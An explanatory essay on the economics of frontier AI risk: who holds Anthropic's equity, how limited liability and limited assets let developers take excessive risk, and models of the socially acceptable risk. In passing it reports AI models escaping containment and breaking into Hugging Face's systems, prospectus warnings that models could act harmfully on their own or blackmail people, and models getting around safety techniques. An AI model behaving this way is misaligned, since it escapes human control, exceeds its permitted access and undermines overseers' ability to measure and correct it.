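# Private Gains and Public Catastrophic Losses in Frontier AI Development

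## Who gains and who loses from frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their investors, founders and employees own shares, which have risen greatly in value because buyers expect the technology to earn a great deal of money. Some of the companies' leaders also believe the technology could, at worst, kill very large numbers of people or even everyone, and most of the people at risk own no shares. Writers in economics, law and philosophy disagree about how far this arrangement pushes developers to take risks that are not worth taking for society as a whole, and about whether it wrongs the people who bear them even when the risks are worth taking. They have proposed remedies ranging from caps on profit to compulsory insurance.

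Equity is an ownership share in a company. Its owner has a claim on what remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders, so equity gains value when the company does and cannot fall below zero. Someone who buys a share for $83 can lose at most $83, but there is no limit on how much the share could gain. AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, either as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set now, or as restricted stock units, which become shares once the employee has stayed long enough.

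The floor at zero comes from limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Modern business relies on this rule because it lets thousands of strangers invest in one large venture without having to watch over each other. It also means that when a company cannot pay all the damages it owes, the people it injured ordinarily have no claim on the shareholders' personal assets.

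An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. The textbook case is factory smoke, which harms neighbours who have no say in the price the factory and its customers agree on. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door for free. People who weigh only their own costs and benefits tend to do too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them.

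Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a driver whose insurance covers every scratch parks a little less carefully. Despite the word "moral", the driver need not be wicked or even aware of the change. A factory's smoke drifts over the neighbours whatever the owner intends, but moral hazard is a claim about conduct, so applying it to a particular company requires some evidence that the company would act differently if it bore the full loss.

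### Who holds the upside

Private companies publish little about their shareholders, so for years outsiders could only guess who owned the specialist AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, largely disclosed its ownership in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file in the United States before it first sells stock to the public. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, and two days later Anthropic (2026) closed the sale at 1.127 billion shares. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, more than any earlier stock-market debut. Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of stock privately at the same price.

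The IPO price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion for the whole company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That "fully diluted" figure counts securities such as options and restricted stock units as shares; without them, the value was about $1.1 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the stock opened at $111.50 and sank to $87.64 during its first three sessions. By December 1, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

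Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI to start the company in January 2021. Each holds about 240 million shares, or some 1.4% of the company, and together they hold about a tenth, according to the prospectus figures in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The $14 billion is based on the share price in a private funding round in the spring. At $83 a share, each stake is worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of that, though the pledges are not legally binding. They have sold very little so far. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that each planned to sell roughly $260 million of stock in the listing, or between 1% and 2% of their holding, so nearly all of each stake still rises and falls with the share price.

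Amazon and Google each hold more of Anthropic than its founders combined. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, though both may have fallen slightly because Anthropic later enlarged the offering. Neither stake carries votes. Both companies invested early and at low prices through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives those prices as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. At $83, the shares are worth roughly 40 or 16 times as much. Amazon has left many of its notes unconverted, which gives it some protection because lenders are normally repaid before shareholders if a company fails,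 and it can still claim the shares if Anthropic does well.

| Holder | Shares, approximately | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders together, before their sales | 1.69 billion | $140 billion |
| Amazon, after the listing | 1.9 billion | $158 billion |
| Amazon, if it converted all its notes | 3.48 billion | $289 billion |
| Google, after the listing | 1.8 billion | $149 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.127 billion | $93.5 billion |

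Dollar values are better for comparing these stakes than the percentages in the press, which seem to be based on different totals. The founders' "tenth" is a share of the fully diluted total, while Amazon's 14.7%, judging by its share count, leaves out most of the options and unconverted notes.

Amazon and Google also gain as suppliers. Anthropic has promised $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google under computing contracts that it cannot cancel, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Venture capital firms and funds also own stakes, but these are known only from press estimates because the prospectus names few shareholders with less than 5%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* estimates that Menlo Ventures has invested about $1 billion since 2023 for a stake now worth more than $14 billion, and that ICONIQ Capital invested $6 billion for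 a stake worth $17 billion. Employees are also large shareholders. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have promised about $23 billion of stock to charity, so their total holdings must be larger.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. It raised about $11 billion in November at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), and according to Exame it now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

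### What Anthropic told the buyers

In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. The company acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization" too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the routes to disaster that Anthropic described. People could use the models to write malware or attack infrastructure, and misuse in biology could do even more harm. The models themselves could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a fault in one model could pass into the training of the next. Anthropic added that its models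 have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions may decline.

These warnings should be read with some caution, because companies have every reason to list whatever might go wrong. A buyer who has been warned is in a weaker position to sue when the shares fall. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Still, 93 of 335 pages is a lot. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The worry also goes beyond legal caution, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven founders, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His figure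 is a guess, and nobody has a tested method for producing a better one, but he gave it despite having about $20 billion riding on the company's success.

The warning was also written for investors, because companies disclose risk factors to tell them what might reduce the value of their shares. Anthropic described even the gravest dangers in those terms. If its models develop faster than its safety measures, it said, the result could be accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". Alarmed investors can decline to buy, but that protects only their money, since a catastrophe of the kind described would reach people whether or not they had heard of the offering.

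### Three sizes of loss

How a loss is shared out depends mostly on how big it is.

Some losses are small enough for the developer to pay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* lists examples Anthropic gave of harm an AI agent might do: bodily injury, property damage, ruined equipment and the release of hazardous substances. A July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, probably also belongs in this category, since OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier that year. If the law makes the developer pay in such cases, the victims are compensated and shareholders bear the loss through a lower share price, so the people who gain from the risk also pay when it goes wrong, as they should.

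Other losses are larger than everything the company owns. A cyberattack that shut down a region's power for weeks could cause such a loss, as could an engineered disease that killed hundreds of thousands. The company would pay until it had nothing left, and its shareholders would lose their stakes. The rest would fall on the injured, on their insurers if they had any, and, through governments, on taxpayers. A founder who had sold $260 million of stock before the disaster would ordinarily keep the money.

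Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is what buyers think its future profits are worth, and a disaster big enough to require that much money would destroy most of that value the same day. A court could reach only the company's cash, equipment and other assets it could sell, and other creditors would also have claims on them. Anthropic took in well over $100 billion in November. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it also has $6.2 billion of debt and has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months. Insurance would provide limited help, and Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

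The worst losses from frontier AI would be uncompensable, meaning too large or too final for any later payment to make up for them. Human extinction is the clear case, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A collapse so complete that courts and banks no longer functioned would also count. Everyone alive would bear such a loss, including founders and investors, and so in a sense would the people who would otherwise have been born. The category has no sharp lower boundary. After an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity, courts might still function and even order somebody to pay, but no sum would make up for the deaths, since even individual deaths are hard to compensate.

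### What people without shares gain

Many people who own no part of any AI company gain from what the companies make, so the phrase "private gains and public losses" is not literally true. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and the vast majority pay nothing, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Users gain whatever the service is worth to them beyond the money they spend and the advertising they see. The largest benefits may still be to come. The founders of Anthropic wrote in their letter to investors that AI, if people manage it well, could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. If a model helped cure a common cancer, the patients would very likely gain more than the shareholders.

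These are partly sellers' forecasts, and the wider benefits are still in dispute. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had so far brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector. He was writing about company finances, so whether users are better off remains an open question. How widely the benefits spread also depends on commercial choices. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company would sometimes build for customers who can pay before it could bring a capability to everyone. He also wrote that it should favour revenue when the same spending could win either more users in one region or more revenue in another. He added that the revenue pays for making the technology cheaper and more widely available, which may well be true.

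People share both the gains and the losses from frontier AI, but in different proportions. A co-founder of Anthropic has the same prospect of better medicine and useful software as anyone else, and also holds about $20 billion in stock. In an extinction, the co-founder dies along with everyone else. In a smaller disaster that bankrupts the company, the co-founder loses the stock, while someone who has never used the product may lose their health or their family and recover only a fraction of what a court awards. Of these two people, only the co-founder has a say in how fast the company develops AI.

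## How limited liability and limited assets cut off a developer's losses

Two limits keep a developer's owners from bearing the full cost of a disaster. Limited liability protects the shareholders from having to pay the company's damages themselves. The company can pay only what it has, so once a court has taken all its assets, a further billion dollars of damages costs it nothing. A person or company that cannot pay the damages a court could order is called judgment-proof.

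Limited liability and limited assets can each exist without the other. A self-employed gas fitter has no limited liability, so a court can take his savings if he blows up a house. If he destroys a whole street, he is judgment-proof for the damage that exceeds what he owns. Partners in an ordinary partnership owe the firm's debts personally, so victims can collect up to the partners' combined wealth rather than only the firm's assets. When a rich company causes a small accident, its shareholders' limited liability makes no difference because the company pays the claim in full.

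Limited liability matters most when the owners are richer than the company. Google held Anthropic shares worth about $149 billion at the offering price. If an accident bankrupted Anthropic, Google would lose that money, but victims ordinarily couldn't reach its search business or cash. American courts do sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make an owner pay, mostly when someone has treated a small company's money as their own or has stripped the company of funds. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) examined about 1,600 such cases and found none in which a court had made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay.

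Some losses never reach the company. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a victim has to trace the harm to the developer, and that someone whose bank login was stolen with an AI model's help may never learn that AI was involved. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think an "enormous" bill is unfair. Economists' models usually leave out these problems and assume that every deserving victim wins in court, so they overstate how well the legal system works.

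### Shavell's model

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how limited assets change behaviour. Someone whose activity might injure others decides how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm *L*. The best choice for society is the one that makes the total of spending and expected harm as small as possible:

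*x* + *p(x)* × *L*

Suppose the law imposes strict liability, under which injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. An injurer with assets *A* can never pay more than *A*, so the total that matters to the injurer is:

*x* + *p(x)* × min(*L*, *A*)

If *A* is at least as large as *L*, the two totals are identical, and self-interest leads the injurer to take the right amount of care. If *A* is smaller, the injurer takes too little. Society benefits from more spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by only one dollar. The injurer stops spending when the last dollar reduces its expected payment by only one dollar, which happens sooner because the payment is smaller than the harm. The further assets fall short of the harm, the less care the injurer takes.

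Shavell's argument also covers the decision to engage in a dangerous activity at all. An injurer who will never pay for the full harm may go ahead even when the activity's total costs exceed its benefits. Such an injurer also has little reason to insure against damages that could never be collected, which is why some writers want to make insurance compulsory.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can train and release a new model. The project is worth $150 billion to the company's owners after its ordinary costs, and $30 billion to everyone else, perhaps through better medicines or cheaper software. The company's assets, counting everything the owners would lose if it failed, are $1,000 billion. There is a 1% chance that the model causes a catastrophe costing $20,000 billion, which is equivalent to two million deaths at $10 million each, somewhat less than the value American regulators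 put on a life. Spending $30 billion on precautions such as longer testing and tighter security would halve the chance of catastrophe to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

For society, building the model without care brings benefits of $180 billion and an expected loss of $200 billion (1% of $20,000 billion), so it is $20 billion worse than doing nothing. Care costs $30 billion, leaves the benefits unchanged and cuts the expected loss to $100 billion. Building the model carefully is therefore the best decision, with an expected net gain of $50 billion.

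The company's own calculation is different because it cannot lose more than its $1,000 billion in assets. Without care, it expects a $150 billion gain minus a loss of 1% of its assets, which leaves $140 billion. Care costs $30 billion and cuts the expected loss to 0.5% of its assets, which leaves $115 billion. A company with unlimited assets would have to pay for the whole catastrophe, so it would expect to lose $50 billion without care and gain $20 billion with it. It would therefore choose care without being required to.

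| Choice | Society | Company with $1,000bn | Company with unlimited assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build without care | −$20bn | +$140bn | −$50bn |
| Build with care | +$50bn | +$115bn | +$20bn |

Skipping care gains the company $25 billion and costs everyone else $95 billion. Even if the company does what is best overall, everyone else receives $30 billion of benefits but bears $95 billion of the $100 billion expected loss, because the company could cover only the remaining $5 billion. A project can therefore benefit society as a whole while leaving people outside the company worse off.

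The $30 billion precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point, so it is worth 0.5% of the invented company's assets to the company, or $5 billion. The company would gain from paying $30 billion only if its assets exceeded $6,000 billion, four times the value that Anthropic's share sale implied. It would still buy a precaution that halved the risk for less than $5 billion. Society would want it to pay up to $100 billion, so it wrongly rejects such precautions when they cost between $5 billion and $100 billion.

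The developer's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they took less care than a court considers reasonable. If a court would accept the $30 billion of care as reasonable, a company that spends the money owes nothing after a catastrophe, while one that does not could lose everything. Care then saves the company a full 1% of its assets in expectation, which exceeds the $30 billion cost once assets pass $3,000 billion. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, makes the general point that strict liability and negligence give different incentives to an injurer who cannot pay in full. The invented developer has too few assets for either rule to make it careful.

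*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts a further complication, raised by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a disaster bankrupts a company, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to the victims, so the victims have in effect paid for the precautions. This makes care cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, and in theory it could even lead a company with few assets to spend too much on care. For rare disasters, this effect is tiny. The hypothetical company would be spending the victims' money only in the 0.5% of cases where the catastrophe happens, so its $30 billion of care effectively costs it $29.85 billion. The assets it needs before care pays for itself fall from $6,000 billion to $5,970 billion.

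### Evidence from polluting industries

Nobody can test the model on AI catastrophes, since none has happened. Industrial pollution is a reasonable substitute because the damage can exceed what the responsible company owns, and because courts have changed the rules on who pays.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied how businesses organize themselves in response to this risk. A large company can hand dangerous work to a small subsidiary, so that if the workers fall ill twenty years later, only the subsidiary's assets are at stake. Ringleb and Wiggins compared American industries between 1967 and 1980 and found that small firms had multiplied most where workers faced the greatest long-term hazards. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations by about 20%. The estimate is rough, because motives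 cannot be determined from counts of firms, and hazardous industries may have attracted small firms for other reasons.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) offers a sharper test because it studies a court ruling that changed the rules for only some companies. American law makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up. Until 1998, federal courts in different regions disagreed about when a parent company also had to pay for its subsidiary's site. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court adopted a narrow rule, under which the parent pays only if it ran the polluting plant itself or if a court would pierce the corporate veil. Parents in regions with stricter rules gained protection, while protection elsewhere stayed roughly the same.

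Akey and Appel compared the change in toxic emissions at the newly protected subsidiaries with the change at the others. Emissions at the protected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. Production did not appear to rise, and most of the increase in emissions seems to have come from lower investment in pollution-reducing equipment. In Shavell's terms, the companies kept up the activity and cut back on care. The effect also varied with how close a firm was to insolvency and how it paid its executives, as expected if the moral hazard comes from people who share more in gains than in losses. The comparison assumes that emissions in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can check directly.

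A later ruling, in a 2008 case involving the company Apex Oil, worked in the opposite direction. A federal court made it harder for companies to shed some clean-up duties in bankruptcy, so more of the cost could fall on their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that bond prices then fell and the interest margins on loans widened. Lenders who stood to lose money had a reason to press for cleaner plants, and pollution also fell among firms that were close to bankruptcy and released the chemicals covered by the ruling.

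Both rulings support the claim that people take more care when more of their own money is at stake. The evidence is much weaker on how large the effect would be at a frontier developer. Toxic emissions are frequent, regulators measure them, and the sums involved are small next to the value of a company like Anthropic. A 5% to 9% increase in routine emissions cannot be converted into an increase in the chance of a single disaster.

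### Should shareholders have this protection?

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the best-known economic defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). They argued that if shareholders owed the company's debts, they would have to watch the managers closely. They would also have to watch each other, since a rich shareholder would pay more if the other rich ones sold their shares to people with nothing. A share would be worth less to a millionaire than to someone with no savings, so no single market price could reflect what investors knew about the company. Spreading savings across a hundred companies would be dangerous, because the failure of any one could ruin the investor. Managers might also turn down risky ventures that were worth attempting.

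Easterbrook and Fischel accepted that limited liability lets companies push some of their risk onto others. Lenders and suppliers can protect themselves by charging more or asking for guarantees, but a stranger injured in an accident cannot. They thought the cost was tolerable, partly because managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy have reason to insure the company. They also observed that courts are readier to hold shareholders liable for a company's debts where the temptation to shift risk is greatest, as with subsidiaries and companies with only a few owners.

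In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay any tort damages their company cannot. A tort is a wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can sue. Shareholders would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers. Each would owe tort damages only in proportion to their holding, so the owner of 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall even if the other shareholders paid nothing. Shareholders would therefore have little need to monitor each other's wealth, and shares could trade at close to one price. That price would fall as soon as investors saw the company taking on a serious hazard, which would put pressure on managers long before an accident.

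Critics doubted that unlimited shareholder liability would work, because suing many thousands of shareholders, some of them abroad, would be slow and expensive. Joseph Grundfest argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that investors would find ways around the rule, and that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom courts could not reach. Share prices would then barely reflect the danger.

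In the invented catastrophe, many shareholders would also be judgment-proof. The company would pay its $1,000 billion and leave a shortfall of $19,000 billion, or $19 for every dollar of assets behind the shares, so a saver with $10,000 in the company would owe $190,000. The proposal could work without every shareholder paying in full, though. Owners benefit financially from taking care once they have more than $6,000 billion at stake, so courts would need to be able to collect only a little over $5,000 billion from shareholders, which is still an enormous amount to recover through lawsuits.

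Frontier AI is a hard case for both defenders and critics of limited liability. Developers need more outside money than almost any other business, and limited liability is very good at attracting it. They may also create larger hazards than any industry Easterbrook and Fischel had in mind. Some of the usual defences apply weakly to the biggest owners, because Amazon and Google do not need protection from the cost of monitoring a company when they supply its computers and each own more than a tenth of its shares. An October 2026 opinion article published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that limited liability is a privilege the state grants on the understanding that a company's harms will be insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. On that view, nobody can keep the bargain for a catastrophe that money cannot repair. Easterbrook and Fischel would probably answer that the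 rule is justified because it makes large investments possible, even where compensation is incomplete. Both claims may be true, in which case the question is whether regulation or some narrower change to liability can control the hazard at a lower cost.

### What a trillion-dollar company has to lose

In a disaster, the owners of a company worth over a trillion dollars would lose the full value of their shares, including the value of profits that no court could have seized. That prospect may discourage them from gambling with the company, so predictions of a developer's behaviour should count the owners' whole loss and not only the company's bank balance. The invented company's $1,000 billion therefore includes that whole loss.

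The objection does not change the conclusion, because the owners must still multiply the loss by a small probability. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on December 1. A precaution that reduced the chance of losing all of it by half a percentage point would be worth $7 billion to the owners, so spending $30 billion on it would still look like a bad investment.

The owners' fear of losing the business can make a developer much more careful about smaller accidents. Suppose a model does $10 billion of damage to its customers' systems, and the news drives away business worth $100 billion. The company then has far more reason to be careful than the damages alone would give it. Trout argues that markets help most in cases like this, where the injured people are customers who can leave. Injured people who were never customers cannot punish the company this way.

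Trout also asked whether frontier companies would be judgment-proof against a liability of $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly would not be, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but many of the start-ups plausibly would be. OpenAI's position was unclear because it might have been able to raise more money, or its investors might have pulled out. He considered xAI much safer than its revenue suggested, given the fortune of its owner, Elon Musk. Trout's figures dated from early 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and could have paid a $20 billion judgment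 several times over.

Trout said he was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. As a rough test, he asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thought they would not, and put more weight on the race for market share and on founders' optimism. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has no obvious commercial reason to play down a problem that insurance could fix. He says the company did not fund the research.

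His conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which he based on the size of insurance policies. The catastrophe in the example is a thousand times larger, and none of these companies could pay for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that tort law cannot give a company enough financial reason to avoid harms that would cost more than the company is worth.

### Computing contracts and the temptation to gamble

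Owners' fear of losing their company's value protects the public only while they have value left to lose. Suppose a developer has fallen behind a rival. Its owners expect it to have $400 billion in assets by the end of the year, but it owes $500 billion under computing contracts, so if nothing changes, its suppliers will take everything and its shares will be worthless. The company could rush out an untested model, with a one-in-five chance of raising its assets to $900 billion and a four-in-five chance of leaving it with $250 billion.

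The gamble leaves the company with $380 billion on average, a loss of $20 billion, not counting any harm the model might do to strangers. The suppliers expect to lose $100 billion, while the owners expect to gain $80 billion because they have a one-in-five chance of keeping the $400 billion left after the bills. A 1% chance of catastrophe would reduce the owners' expected gain by less than $1 billion, since they already lose everything in most outcomes. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and many insolvent American savings banks did it in the 1980s with government-guaranteed deposits.

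Anthropic's spending commitments are large enough to make insolvency worth considering. About half of the $900 billion it has committed to spend falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). From March, it can end its contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously fails to deliver. Infobae reports that about $214 billion of an earlier total of $895 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. That leaves about $680 billion on firmer terms.

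Anthropic's income is much less certain. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that most of the company's customers pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year at that rate.

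Anthropic is not in the position of the failing developer. In September it held nearly twice what it owed over the following year, and it raised well over $100 billion more in November. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, considers the company profitable and notes that by June it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, which indicates some risk of default but no emergency. While a company is this far from insolvency, large fixed bills may make it more careful, because an accident that drove customers away would leave it with the bills and no income. It would be tempted to gamble if growth stalled for so long that its shares were close to worthless.

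The contracts would also reduce what victims could collect. A company in an American bankruptcy can abandon its contracts, and its suppliers can then claim damages alongside the people it injured. Secured lenders are paid before both groups. If suppliers claimed $300 billion and victims $100 billion, the victims would get a quarter of whatever remained after the secured lenders were paid.

The Common Dreams article makes a different complaint, that commitments of this size discourage any pause, even one the company's own safety researchers recommend. The strength of this effect depends on what the company would pause. Tom's Hardware reports that less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, who wanted more than the company could supply. If Anthropic stopped training new models for a few months, it could probably use some of the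 idle machines to serve paying customers, though it would fall behind its rivals. Withdrawing a model already on sale would be harder, because the revenue could disappear within weeks while the payments to suppliers continued for years.

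## How far private risk-taking exceeds the social optimum

Whether a developer takes too much risk depends on how much risk is best for society. That amount is rarely zero, because a society that refused every risk would also give up cures and higher incomes. Economists first work out the social optimum, the choice a well-meaning planner would make after counting everyone's gains and losses. Then they compare it with what a private company would choose in the same position.

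### How much risk is worth taking

In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, five times the long-run American growth rate, and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on how much people value being richer compared with being alive. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, describes this with a utility function that economists use widely:

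*u(c)* = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, death has a utility of zero, and *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

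Utility has an upper limit of *ū* if γ is above 1, but no upper limit if γ is 1. With γ at 2 and average American consumption as the unit, today's average American has a utility of 6 in Jones's figures, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

American regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If running the AI for a year carries a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss equals 6% of a year's consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance that everyone dies is one in three. If γ is 2, society stops after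 four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, and society should never start, whatever the value of γ.

Jones also models adopting the AI as a single gamble, in which either everyone dies immediately or everyone enjoys the benefits from then on. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. In the last two columns, he assumes that AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

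| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the alternative is to stay at a utility of 6 forever, moving to 7 justifies at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would have delivered part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

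When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. The curvature of utility does not reduce the value of added years of life, because they are measured in the same units as the years lost to early death. Adding longer lives also reverses a common argument for caution on behalf of future generations. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% in one of Jones's cases with a very low discount rate.

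Jones calls his yearly risk rates of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. The many people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows. The model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. People on low incomes have more to gain from growth, so Jones expects them to accept greater risks than rich people would.

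### What safety is worth to the public and to the company

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending on the missing safety research would be justified. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. He compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

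The sum depends heavily on the assumptions. According to an investment newsletter, *Preventing the terminator scenario*, halving the assumed risk gives 8.3% of GDP a year, and assuming safety work removes a fifth of the risk instead of half gives 5.9%. Counting children and grandchildren raises the sum to 29.5%. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the exact right figure.

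Even the 1% would come to a little over $300 billion a year in the United States, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its public offering. No company has a commercial reason to spend that much. At $100,000 each, about 340 million Americans would together pay $34 trillion to avoid a 1% risk of extinction. Anthropic's shareholders, considering only their shares, would pay 1% of the company's value, or about $14 billion. They would also want to stay alive, but the value of their shares is only about 1/2,400 of what is at stake for Americans alone.

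### Adopting a dangerous technology too quickly

Jones's planner decides everything at the start, whereas *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns over time. Each sector of the economy, such as schools or banking, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to go back, just as schools might be unable to remove chatbots after finding that they harm learning.

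A sector should switch when the extra output outweighs the danger of getting stuck. In a slightly simplified form, the condition is:

*N* − *O* > *p* × *s* × [*O* / (*r* − *a*) + (*d* − 1) × *N* / (*r* − *b*)]

The left side is the new technology's yearly output, *N*, minus what the old one would have produced, *O*. On the right, *p* is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, and *s* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology, which equals the old technology's lost output plus the harm from the new one, minus the new one's output. The harm is *d* times the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate, *r*, minus a growth rate (*a* for the old technology, *b* for the new one) converts a yearly amount that grows forever into a present value.

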